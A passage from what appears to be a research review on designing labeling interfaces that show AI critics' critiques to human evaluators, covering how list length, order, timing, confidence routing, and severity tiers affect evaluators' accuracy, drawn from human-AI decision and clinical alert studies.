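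*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) gives another reason to expect better judgments of criticism. It suggests that judging a critique shifts people's attention from details to general principles of evaluation and gives them a structure to work from. The paper offers this as a likely explanation for its results with people. Neither effect would help with a critique whose truth depends on one obscure detail.

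Evaluators also have to judge whether a critique is true and whether it matters. They may correctly accept that a flaw is real but give it too much weight, for example by taking two points off an answer for a nitpick.

Prior belief may also lead evaluators to reject valid critiques. In the Recchia experiments, people began with a reason to trust the model's answer, and their research strengthened that trust. An evaluator who has already decided that an answer is good may look for reasons to dismiss a critique of it.

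Recchia and colleagues report in the extended version of their paper that, in the first of those experiments, people who had read the model's arguments for both possible answers moved less toward the answer it favored. Talking to the model multiplied the odds they gave that answer by about three, compared with about five for people who had not read the arguments. Reading the arguments did not reduce this shift significantly more when the model was wrong. This fits a general loss of trust better than an improved ability to spot errors, but the test was weak because each person saw only one question that the model had answered wrongly.

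In 72 cases, people in that experiment reached the correct answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they got the model to contradict itself or pieced the truth together from several of its replies. An evaluator with a fixed list of critiques cannot question the critic this way, but two critiques that contradict each other would provide a similar clue.

### What a direct test needs

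Riley and colleagues planted false marks but no marks they knew to be valid, and Zouhar and colleagues planted known flaws but left them unmarked. A direct test of filtering would combine the two, using written critiques:

1. Experts assemble flawed answers, each with a flaw they can describe exactly, and sound answers of similar length and difficulty.
2. For each flawed answer, the researchers prepare a critique that names the flaw. For all the answers, they add false critiques that a real critic has written and experts have confirmed to be wrong. Random complaints would be too easy to reject. Nitpicks form a separate group, since they are true.
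3. Each evaluator sees lists of one, four or eight critiques, assigned at random, while a control group sees none. The share of false critiques stays the same at every length, so that a longer list is not also a worse one.
4. The evaluator accepts or rejects each critique, then gives a verdict on the answer.

False critiques have to appear on flawed answers as well as sound ones. Otherwise, an evaluator who rejects a flawed answer because of an invented flaw would get full credit. The share of false critiques should also be close to what a critic produces in real use, because an unusually high share rewards evaluators who reject every critique.

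The acceptance rates for valid and false critiques would then show how a longer list affects evaluators. If they accept fewer valid critiques from long lists but no fewer false ones, the extra reading is reducing their attention. If both rates fall, they have become more skeptical of the critic. If both rise, that would suggest they have stopped checking. Comparison with the control group shows whether their final verdicts are better or worse than unaided ones.

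If evaluators accept about 20% of false critiques, such a test would need roughly 250 judgments at each list length to estimate that rate to within five percentage points. In practice it would need more, because judgments by the same person, or of the same critique, tend to be similar. The researchers should also report the rate for each evaluator, since an average of 20% could mean that every evaluator occasionally accepts a false critique or that a few evaluators accept nearly all of them.

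## Whether order and timing change the verdict

Anchoring and automation bias can both begin when a person sees the machine's output before forming an opinion. A rating screen could instead ask for a rating first and show the critiques afterward. The critiques also have to appear in some order. Researchers have tested the timing of AI advice in several experiments, but they have hardly studied the order of critiques.

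### Judging before the advice appears

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation right away. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first. They made an initial decision that they could revise after seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

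| Chose the right ingredient to remove | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Designs that made people think first | 57% | 27% |

The three designs helped people resist wrong suggestions, though people with no AI still did much better on the meals where the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy was the same as with immediate suggestions, which implies that people using the three designs did slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67% correct, compared with 72%). Buçinca and colleagues combined the three designs in their main results and found no significant differences between them, so the experiment cannot show the effect of judging first by itself.

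In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) varied only when experts saw an AI's output. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. The AI gave each finding a confidence score and flagged those that scored 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output alongside the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own diagnosis first, then saw the output and could revise it.

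Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who judged first. The effect was clearest around the 60% cutoff for flagging. The first group reported 20% of the findings that scored just below the cutoff and 48% of those just above it, while those who judged first reported 25% and 40%. A slightly higher score should make only a slight difference, so the larger jump in the first group suggests that the flag itself influenced them.

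Accuracy was about the same whether radiologists saw the AI's assessment first (91%) or judged first (90%). The AI alone reached 94%. Radiologists who saw its assessment first seemed to do a little better when it was right and a little worse when it was wrong, but with 19 radiologists, these differences could be due to chance.

In a third study, people who judged first lost most of their advantage once they saw the AI's mistake. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 people read witness testimony in three criminal cases and rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI also assessed each case and contradicted the testimony in one. Half gave their own judgment, then saw the AI's assessment and chose whether to confirm or change it. The other half did these steps in reverse order.

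| Correct in the case the AI got wrong | Own judgment | Confirming or changing the AI's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Judged first | 66% | 43% |
| Saw the AI first | 37% | 34% |

The 66% comes from people who had not yet seen the AI's assessment of that case. After they saw it, the remaining difference between the groups could have been due to chance. In a second experiment, with 260 people and clearer testimony, 31% of those who judged first and 30% of those who saw the AI's assessment first correctly judged all three cases the AI got wrong.

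In the first experiment, only ten of the 74 people who judged first fully adopted the AI's wrong verdict, while 32 others settled on "medium", so the error mostly made people unsure. A false critique could similarly lead an evaluator to lower a good rating from 6 to 4 without really believing the objection. A company that stored only the final rating would lose most of what it gained by asking for a judgment first.

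### When the first judgment becomes an anchor

People who judge first may cling to their own answer. The radiologists who diagnosed before seeing the AI's output changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses afterward. They revised about 5% of the diagnoses on which they had disagreed with the AI, although it was more accurate than they were. Evaluators who commit to a rating before reading critiques may likewise dismiss valid ones.

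This attachment seems weaker when several sources disagree with the person. Participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's panel experiment also judged first, but on the income task they usually gave up even a correct answer when all three advisers opposed it. An evaluator might therefore keep a first rating after reading a single false critique but abandon it after reading a list of eight. Critiques also give reasons, whereas the radiologists saw only flags and scores, so the 5% figure may understate how often evaluators would change their minds.

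The radiology study did not support another objection, that judging first takes longer. The median time per X-ray was 139 seconds for radiologists who judged first and 152 seconds for those who saw the AI's output from the start, and the averages were almost equal. But times ranged from about a minute per X-ray for the fastest radiologist to more than six minutes for the slowest, so the study could easily have missed a moderate delay.

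Judging first may be a poor choice for people in a hurry. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people received seven documents about a water contamination dispute and wrote an essay on whether the city should accept the polluter's offer. They could use an AI chatbot during the first third of the task, the last third, the whole task or not at all.

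When people had ten minutes for the task, those who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone. The average score was 3.80 with early access and 2.75 with no chatbot. But when people had 30 minutes, those who began alone tended to do better. People who had the chatbot from the start remembered less of the documents than people who never had it.

An evaluator with two minutes to judge a long answer may likewise do better if they see the critiques from the start. The comparison is loose, because Zhi and colleagues scored essays mainly by counting valid arguments, which a chatbot can supply directly, while an evaluator has to decide whether the critic's arguments are valid.

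### Keeping the two judgments separate

Instead of asking people to revise their judgment, a company can combine it with the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* tests a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. Let *h* be the accuracy of each person and *a* the accuracy of the AI. If their errors are independent,

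accuracy = *ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)*ah*

The procedure is right when the first person and the AI are both right, or when only one of them is right and the second person sides with that one. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the procedure is right about 83% of the time.

The researchers applied this procedure to ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. In all ten, it was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. The difference came from how each method settled disagreements.

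| Reached the right answer after a disagreement | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person who saw the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| Second person who had not seen it | 71% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. In a typical 100 cases, the AI disagreed with the first person and was right in about 21 and wrong in about 13. The second person therefore gained about eight correct answers in those 21 cases and lost about four in the other 13.

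When the AI was wrong, the second person agreed with it more than half the time without having seen its answer, presumably because the same cases mislead people and machines. This suggests that independent judgment gives only limited protection against machine errors. The procedure did better overall only because the AI was right 77% of the time.

The comparison also favors the procedure in some ways. The procedure used a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, while the people with AI advice worked alone. The researchers calculated its results from judgments that people had already made, so nobody has tested it in practice. In some of the datasets, people had the advice from the start, so the results do not measure only how people revise a first judgment.

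Applying the procedure to critiques would require turning the critic's output into a verdict, for instance by counting any severe objection as a vote against the answer. This would not work with a critic that objects to every answer. The second person would also judge without seeing the critic's reasons, so they might miss a flaw that is hard to find but easy to confirm.

### Labels the machine fills in

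A pre-filled label is an answer that the machine enters in advance and that stands unless the person changes it. The person may never form a separate judgment.

Agudo and colleagues modeled their experiments on RisCanvi, a system that estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia, Spain, will reoffend. An official then confirms or changes each estimate. Officials disagree with the system 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend.

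The 3.2% figure includes all the estimates officials were right to confirm, so it does not measure how often they accept a mistake. Changing an estimate also takes more work, since a second person has to approve the change. In the first experiment, where a change took only an extra click or two, 17% of participants accepted the AI's wrong verdict.

The closest evidence in text annotation comes from the translators who started from existing error marks and kept some of the planted false ones. They could check each mark against the text, but a subjective label, such as whether a chatbot's reply is condescending, is harder to check. Reasonable people disagree about such labels, so an annotator may see no reason to change the one already on the screen.

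In the radiology study, timing mattered mainly for findings that radiologists often disagree about. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 73% of the flagged findings in this group, compared with 64% for those who made their own judgment first. Timing made almost no difference on the remaining findings. It also made little difference on findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because the radiologists examined those more carefully.

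Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start also agreed with each other more, scoring 0.55 on a standard measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.49 for those who judged first. With subjective labels, this higher agreement could hide real differences of opinion. If a company tested its AI against labels that the AI had pre-filled, the AI would look more accurate than it is.

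### Criticizing the person's own reasoning

Most of these studies gave people a suggested answer. *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (Tian, Amin and Yin, 2026) instead gave people critiques of a judgment they had already made. Its 402 participants predicted whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price from eight features, such as living area and kitchen quality.

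In the critique group, each person chose a price range, selected the features that supported it and rated their confidence. The AI calculated how likely that price range was given only the selected features. It then added or removed one feature at a time to see how the likelihood changed. It could raise three kinds of objection:

- the person had left out a feature that mattered
- the person had relied on a feature that counted against their answer
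- other features made a good case for a different price range.

Before showing its calculation, the system had the person estimate how the change would affect their own confidence. It then showed the AI's figure beside the corresponding figure from past sales, but never showed which price range the AI would have chosen. A comparison group saw the AI's prediction with an explanation.

| | Saw the AI's prediction | Saw the AI's critiques |
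|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | 67% | 54% |
| Gave a different answer when the AI was right | 20% | 28% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after an initial disagreement | 41% | 24% |

With critiques, each person gave on average about 0.25 fewer wrong answers that matched the AI's, but also about 0.63 fewer right ones. The loss was larger than the gain because the AI was right on eight of the ten assisted tasks. This helps explain why people who saw critiques were not significantly more accurate than people working alone, while people who saw the AI's prediction were.

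People in the critique group never saw the AI's prediction, so they could not copy it, and this rather than better reasoning may explain some of the fall in wrong answers. But another group, who also didn't see the prediction, saw evidence for and against each price range and switched to the AI's answer 39% of the time. Hiding the prediction therefore does not fully explain why people with critiques switched so rarely. Explaining their answer may have made them more attached to it, or they may have found the critiques unconvincing.

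Participants who saw critiques also reported more mental demand (3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for those who saw a prediction), and 75 of 102 said they would rather have had the prediction. An early version of the system also pointed out irrelevant features in people's reasoning, but Tian and colleagues removed those critiques after test users complained of too much information. This is some of the most direct evidence that people can find a set of critiques too long, but it comes from test users' comments, and the researchers did not report whether the shorter set improved accuracy.

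### The order of critiques within a list

Tian and colleagues' system presented its points in a fixed order: first the features on which the person and the AI agreed, then missing and unreliable features, and finally the case for a different answer. The researchers suggested that a system could instead show all the critiques at once, or begin with the opposing case when the AI was confident in it, but tested neither. The Saunders study always sorted critiques by helpfulness score, so it cannot show whether another order would have changed the ratings.

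Psychological theory offers some predictions. In 1992, the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the belief-adjustment model, in which a person updates an opinion with each new piece of evidence:

*S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ + *w*ₖ[*s*(*x*ₖ) − *R*]

Here *S*ₖ₋₁ is the opinion before the new evidence and *S*ₖ the opinion after it. The term *s*(*x*ₖ) is the person's assessment of the new evidence, *w*ₖ is the weight they give it, and *R* is the reference point they compare it with.

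When people estimate a quantity, such as a score, their reference point is their current opinion, and they move the score toward the value each critique suggests. Suppose an evaluator starts at 6 out of 7 and reads one strong objection that alone would justify a 2 and three weak ones that would each justify a 5. For simplicity, assume the evaluator moves halfway toward each value.

If the strong objection comes first, the score falls to 4, then rises to 4.5, 4.75 and about 4.9 as the weak objections dilute its effect. If it comes last, the score drifts down to 5.1 and then drops to about 3.6. The last critique has the most influence, which psychologists call a recency effect.

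The prediction changes if the evaluator reads the whole list before giving a score. In the model, the first critique can then serve as the anchor, and the evaluator makes a single adjustment for all the others. With the strong objection first, the evaluator starts at 2 and moves halfway to 5, the average of the other three, ending at 3.5. With the strong objection last, the evaluator starts at 5 and moves halfway to 4, ending at 4.5. The first critique now has the most influence, which is a primacy effect.

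| Final score out of 7 | Strong objection first | Strong objection last |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator revises the score after each critique | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| Evaluator reads all four, then gives a score | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Order may not matter when the evaluator is deciding whether an answer is flawed. In the model, a person judging whether a claim is true compares evidence with a neutral point, so every objection lowers their belief in the answer, in proportion to the belief that remains. Suppose an evaluator is 80% sure that an answer is sound, the strong objection removes half of that belief, and each of the three weak ones removes a tenth of what is left. The evaluator ends up about 29% sure whatever the order, because the order of multiplication doesn't change the result.

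The model also predicts that people become less sensitive to new evidence as a series grows longer, which gives the first items in a long list more influence. But when each item is complicated, people may revise their opinion as they read, even if they give a score only at the end, and this gives the last items more influence. A list of eight detailed critiques is both long and complicated, so the model doesn't firmly predict whether the first or last critiques would have more influence.

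These order effects are all inferences from a general theory of belief, and it is unclear whether any of them apply to critiques. Researchers could easily test this directly by showing half of the evaluators a list with its strongest critique first and the other half the same list reversed, then comparing the two groups' verdicts on answers of known quality.

### Early mistakes and later trust

The first few critiques an evaluator sees in a working day may also affect how they treat later ones, but the evidence is mixed. Three wrong suggestions at the start made no noticeable difference in *Bias in the Loop*. But the translators in the Zouhar study became warier of the AI's marks just after it had missed errors, and one developer described lasting distrust of a review bot that had started out noisy.

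These results may differ because the studies varied in how many errors people saw and how obvious those errors were. Three wrong figures in a company report are easier to overlook than months of useless comments. In their second experiment, Agudo and colleagues always made the first assessment correct to give participants some confidence in the AI, so their results provide little evidence about a system that makes errors from the start.

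A critic's early errors can reduce trust only if evaluators notice them, and evaluators seldom learn whether a critique they accepted was valid. An evaluator who accepted several false critiques early on might trust the critic more later, because it would seem to have found flaws they had missed.

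## How to design a labeling interface with machine critiques

Besides objections, a critic's output may include the sources it searched, the passages it relied on, its reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score. The designer of a rating screen can show or hide each part. The most direct evidence on which parts to show comes from Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who gave different groups of people different parts of the same fact-checker's output.

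### Quotes, reasons and verdicts

The fact-checker split each sentence into claims and searched the web for information that supported or contradicted each one. It selected quotes, which a program checked word for word against the search results. It then explained whether each claim was accurate and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and used the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that reached that verdict, so 31 out of 50 valid runs would give 62% confidence.

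Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, rated sentences. One group had no help, and eight saw different combinations of search results, quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The tenth group saw two full outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower.

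| What people saw | Correct on all 280 sentences | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing outputs | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

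The 45% follows from the other figures in its row, because the fact-checker was right on 60.5% of these sentences.

Only search results with quotes significantly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right but hurt about as much when it was wrong, which canceled most of the benefit. A verdict shown alone did not significantly mislead people, but a verdict with either reasoning or a confidence score did. People relied too much on the AI even though the screen labeled the fact-check experimental and warned that it could be misleading.

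People who saw two opposing outputs performed about as well as people with no help, and may have ignored the outputs. They had twice as much text to read as any other group, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides. Evaluators could also ignore a long list of critiques, though nobody tested whether length was the reason here.

Paying people a bonus for accuracy did not reduce overreliance. Every form of assistance also slowed people down, and search results alone took the most time.

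### Routing by AI confidence

The 280 sentences were the ones Jain and colleagues would send to people under a procedure they call hybridization, which keeps the AI's verdict when its confidence is above a threshold and has people rate everything else.

| Who rated the sentences | Correct on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without help | 89.3% |
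| AI when confident, otherwise people with search results and quotes | 91.3% |

Routing works when the AI's confidence predicts its accuracy well and people are more accurate than the AI where its confidence is low. On the 280 sentences, the majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time, and the AI was right 60.5% of the time. With quotes, the majority vote was right 84.5% of the time.

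However, routing can't correct the AI's confident mistakes. The AI's accuracy implies about 236 errors across the full set, about 125 of them on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold. Nobody would see those errors unless the team also checked some of the confident verdicts. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

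The benefit of the quotes is less certain than that of routing. Some of the people who achieved 91.3% accuracy had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of their result. In a later round, which averaged 471 people in each of four groups, unaided accuracy on the low-confidence sentences rose from 67.3% to 74.1%. Quotes no longer made a significant difference, and people who saw the full output with its verdicts and confidence did worse, at 70.0%. Routing still worked, with 90.3% accuracy when people had no help and 90.5% when they had quotes. The best design for a labeling team is therefore likely to change as its evaluators gain experience.

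### When to automate and when to assist

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a method for deciding which cases to send to people. Let *x* be the AI's probability that a statement is true, adjusted so that, for example, 70% of the statements with an *x* of 0.7 really are true. If the AI decides, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Let *V*(*x*) be the share of such statements that people judge correctly after seeing *x*. A person should decide when

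*V*(*x*) > max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

and the AI should decide otherwise. Once researchers have measured *V*, they can predict the accuracy of many other designs without testing each one. This assumes that people respond only to the probability they see, and not to how the system chose which cases to send them.

To measure *V*, the researchers had 1,501 people each judge 30 statements from a database of claims based on Wikipedia, while showing them GPT-4o's probability for each statement. When the probability was 0.5, equivalent to guessing, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people did worse than they would have by following the AI. A second experiment tested five designs.

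| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without AI help | 68.9% |
| People, who saw the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People, who saw only one of three levels of probability | 72.5% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without AI help | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who saw its probability | 74.9% |

The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time. Routing therefore helped, but showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases added almost nothing. A probability close to 0.5 is uninformative, but people can use a quote to settle a question even when the AI is unsure of its verdict.

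People in this experiment gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in what they had found themselves. Correcting that overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for correcting their distrust of the AI. In the DeepMind experiment, people followed wrong verdicts too readily when they came with reasons. The results probably differ because a bare probability contains no argument to persuade people. Critiques always contain an argument, so overreliance is probably the greater danger for evaluators.

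In an August 2026 revision of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the results of using GPT-5.6 Sol, which was right on 86.4% of a sample of the statements when it could search the web. The best design would still send people 13.9% of the statements, but accuracy would rise by less than half a percentage point. If people saw Sol's probability and decided every case, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These estimates assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

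As with the DeepMind procedure, people should still rate a random sample of the cases that the AI decides.

### Letting the critic stay silent

A critic model that can report no flaws raises fewer false alarms than one that must report a flaw in every answer, but it also misses some flaws it would otherwise have mentioned.

A stricter critic misses more flaws, but this may harm evaluators' judgments less than expected. *Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) compared alarms that sounded on weak evidence with alarms that needed stronger evidence, while people also worked on another task. The stricter alarm missed more faults by itself, but the people using it missed the fewest, presumably because they took its warnings more seriously. Evaluators can check critiques, so they may gain less from a stricter critic than people who only hear an alarm gain from a stricter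 alarm.

*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* reports less benefit from removing warnings at a Baltimore hospital, which stopped showing intermediate-severity alerts in 2014. The share of medication orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the share of those orders that staff withdrew rose from 5.3% to 7.4%. But the number of orders they withdrew fell, from about 3,300 in five months to about 2,900.

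The study also measured responses to other kinds of alert, which the hospital had left in place. If shorter lists had made staff more attentive, they should have accepted more of these. Instead, among orders with a single alert, acceptance of warnings about duplicate drugs stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy warnings fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. Staff accepted a larger share of the remaining interaction alerts (3.9%, up from 2.1%), but those were the more severe ones, which they may have accepted more often even before the change.

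Letting the critic return no critique for some answers seems reasonable, mainly because it spares evaluators false alarms. It is less clear that they will make good use of the attention this saves. They may also take a missing critique as a sign that the answer is good, as some mammogram readers seem to have done. To discourage this, a team could switch the critic off for a random tenth of answers without telling evaluators which ones. Evaluators would then have a reason to read every answer closely, and the team would collect some ratings that the critic had not influenced.

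### Merging repeats

Repeated critiques add reading without adding anything to check. A program could merge them in three steps:

1. Group the critiques that concern the same passage of the answer.
2. Within each group, combine those that claim the same flaw, and keep the most specific version.
3. Keep critiques that claim different flaws separate, even if they concern the same passage.

In the Moon example, the vaguer critique about the wrong astronaut staying in orbit would be merged into the one that names Collins and Aldrin. The critiques about the landing date and the landing site would remain.

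If several critics whose errors are largely independent reviewed the answer, the screen could show how many raised the objection and how many did not. If the critiques all came from one model, it is safer to show the merged critique without a count.

A labeling team could also check for critiques that repeat across answers by counting how often each kind appears and how often evaluators reject it. According to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, one combination of two types of blood thinner produced 49.8% of the alerts in a hospital's study of 38,409 "very severe" warnings, so correcting one rule could have removed many of them. Since people who have dismissed a warning rarely accept it the next time, a critique that evaluators nearly always reject is a good candidate for removal, provided experts agree it is usually wrong.

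### Capping and ranking the list

The evidence for any particular limit on how many critiques to show is weak. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* (Stanton et al.) cites a 1972 finding that skilled plant operators facing seven alarms at once never seemed to use more than four, and often used only one. But those operators were diagnosing a single fault, and several of the alarms may have had the same cause. Critiques may point to unrelated flaws, and contractors in the Saunders study listed more objections when they saw eight critiques than when they saw four.

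How a team chooses which critiques to drop may matter more than how many it keeps. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* gives a medical example, a system that predicted nine symptoms in cancer patients. When the alarm for each symptom sounded before 10% of treatments, at least one alarm sounded before 35.7% of them. The researchers simulated two ways of reducing that 35.7% to 10%.

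- They gave every symptom the same alarm rate, about 1.1%. Alarms were right more often but caught fewer cases.
- They applied one threshold to all symptoms, so that an alarm sounded only when the predicted risk was at least 41%. Precision rose for seven of the nine symptoms, but the system no longer gave any alarms for anxiety or nausea, which worsened least often.

Ranking all critiques together by confidence could hide a whole category of them. Suppose a critic usually assigns higher confidence to critiques of spelling than to critiques of dangerous medical advice. If the screen shows only the three critiques with the highest confidence, all three could be about spelling, and the evaluator wouldn't see the one about the medical advice.

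Teams would benefit from ranking critiques by the chance that each is valid multiplied by the harm of the flaw it describes. A critique with a 40% chance of correctly identifying a dangerous dose would rank above one with a 95% chance of correctly identifying a misspelled word. Teams could also reserve a place for the best critique in each category of flaw that evaluators must not miss. The break-even rule still applies to each critique, so a place should stay empty when no critique for it is worth the time to check.

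A sensible starting point would be to show three or four critiques and put the rest behind a button. This is a guess based on little evidence, and a team can use the test at the end of this section to check whether it suits them.

### Tiers of likelihood and severity

A screen can mark doubtful critiques as doubtful instead of hiding them. Alarm researchers have tested this approach with likelihood alarms, which use several colors to show how likely a fault is. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk had 44 students decide whether to repair containers of chemicals while also doing arithmetic. Of 100 containers, 30 were faulty. Each of the three alarm systems flagged 68 containers, but they divided the warnings differently.

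| Alarm system | Warning | Number of warnings | Share that were true | Number people acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three stages | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four stages | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Each system also used green for containers it classified as sound. People made fewer wrong decisions with three stages than with two, and fewer still with four. The improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of faults people missed did not differ significantly.

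People using the four-stage alarm almost completely ignored the yellow warnings, treating them like green ones. The researchers suspected that a two-stage alarm with a stricter threshold would have worked just as well, and a later experiment by Zirk and colleagues supported this. Both alarms helped people tell real faults from false ones, and people missed fewer faults with the strict two-stage alarm. A designer might as well hide the lowest tier of critiques if evaluators always ignore it.

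In *The more the better?*, people made more correct decisions with four or five stages than with three, but five was no better than four. A study of baggage screening, *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, suggests that graded warnings may hinder people when the AI is very accurate. As the AI's reliability rose from 70% to 80%, people's discrimination with four-level warnings improved, but it declined at 90%, while with simple warnings it kept improving. The study had only six people at each level of reliability, so this is weak evidence.

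The students in the container experiment could not check whether a warning was true, but evaluators can. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey let people check alarms in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, and found no advantage for graded alarms over simple ones when checking became harder. Graded warnings may therefore help evaluators less than they helped the students.

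Hospitals use tiers to sort drug interaction alerts by severity. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two medical centers that used the same service to check for drug interactions. Doctors complied with 29% of alerts at the center that displayed them by severity and 10% at the center that did not. For the most severe alerts, compliance was 100% and 34%, but the tiered system blocked those orders outright, which would produce high compliance whether or not doctors paid attention to the label. The comparison for moderately severe alerts (also 29% and 10%) is more useful, although the two centers may have differed in other ways. The study measured compliance, so it can't show whether the doctors' decisions were better.

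A severity label also loses its meaning if too many warnings carry it. In the hospital where one drug combination produced half of the "very severe" alerts, doctors overrode 88.2% of them. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases, so most of those alerts were probably not urgent.

A single color can't show both how likely a critique is to be true and how severe the problem would be. The complaint that the Moon answer omits the landing site is certainly true but minor, while a claim that a medical answer gives a fatal dose may be doubtful but very serious. One workable arrangement would rank critiques by likelihood and severity together, then give each a short label such as "serious if true" or "minor". Two or three labels are probably enough. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people who saw only three levels of probability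 did as well as people who saw the exact figure.

### Quotation before verdict

The DeepMind results suggest that a critique should begin with something the evaluator can check. For the Moon answer, the screen could first show the sentence claiming that Collins walked on the surface, next to a passage from a NASA history that says he stayed in orbit. The evaluator would decide whether the two conflict, and could then click to see the critic's explanation. A program should confirm that both quotes are exact, as one did for the fact-checker.

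This design has better experimental support than any other choice for the screen, but the support comes from one series of experiments on single factual sentences, and the advantage had disappeared by the later round. The design is also hard to apply to some flaws. No quote can show that an answer is badly organized, and the evaluator may need the critic's reasoning to see a gap in a mathematical argument.

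Quotes from a critic could also be more misleading than quotes from a fact-checker. The DeepMind system looked for evidence on both sides, but a critic that looks only for flaws may pick the one source that contradicts a sound answer. The designer could have the critic, or a second model, also search for support for the disputed sentence and show both results. Twice as much text might make people stop reading, so the quotes should be short.

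### A first rating before the critiques

Asking evaluators for a rating before they see the critiques reduces the critiques' influence at first, but in several experiments much of that benefit disappeared when people revised their answers. The main reason to collect a first rating is therefore to measure how the critiques change evaluators' ratings.

The interface in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) is an example of what to record. A medical annotator first notes the features they can see in an image, makes a diagnosis and rates their confidence. The interface then shows the AI's diagnosis and confidence, along with a heatmap of the areas that influenced the AI's diagnosis. The annotator makes a final decision and rates their confidence again. With an independent answer key, a researcher can see who abandoned a correct diagnosis because the AI was wrong and who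 kept an incorrect one when the AI was right.

Ratings made before evaluators see the critiques also provide a reference that the AI has not influenced. For *EduPanel*, 12 experts rated teaching videos before they saw the AI judge's scores. The researchers dropped the highest and lowest of the 12 ratings and averaged the others. They needed this second reference because AI feedback had influenced their main one, which could have made the AI look more accurate than it was.

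Asking for two ratings of every answer would be expensive, so a team could ask for a first rating on only a random fifth of answers and permanently store both ratings for those answers.

### Accept and reject buttons

Buttons beside each critique let a team measure how often evaluators accept valid and false critiques. The Baltimore hospital didn't have a button for each alert. A single order could trigger as many as 21 alerts, all shown in one window with one button to override them and one to withdraw the order. When a doctor withdrew an order after several alerts, nobody could tell which one had persuaded the doctor, so the researchers had to analyze orders with a single alert separately.

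Two buttons may be too few. In a study of a Saudi hospital, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors had overridden 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. Yet the reason they gave for 33% of the overrides was that they would monitor the patient as recommended, and for another 27.1% that they would adjust the dose as recommended. On paper, doctors had rejected these warnings, but they said they would follow the advice in them. An evaluator who agrees with a nitpick but leaves the rating unchanged would create the same confusion. Four choices would avoid it:

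- valid, and it affects the rating
- valid, but too minor to affect the rating
- false
- can't tell.

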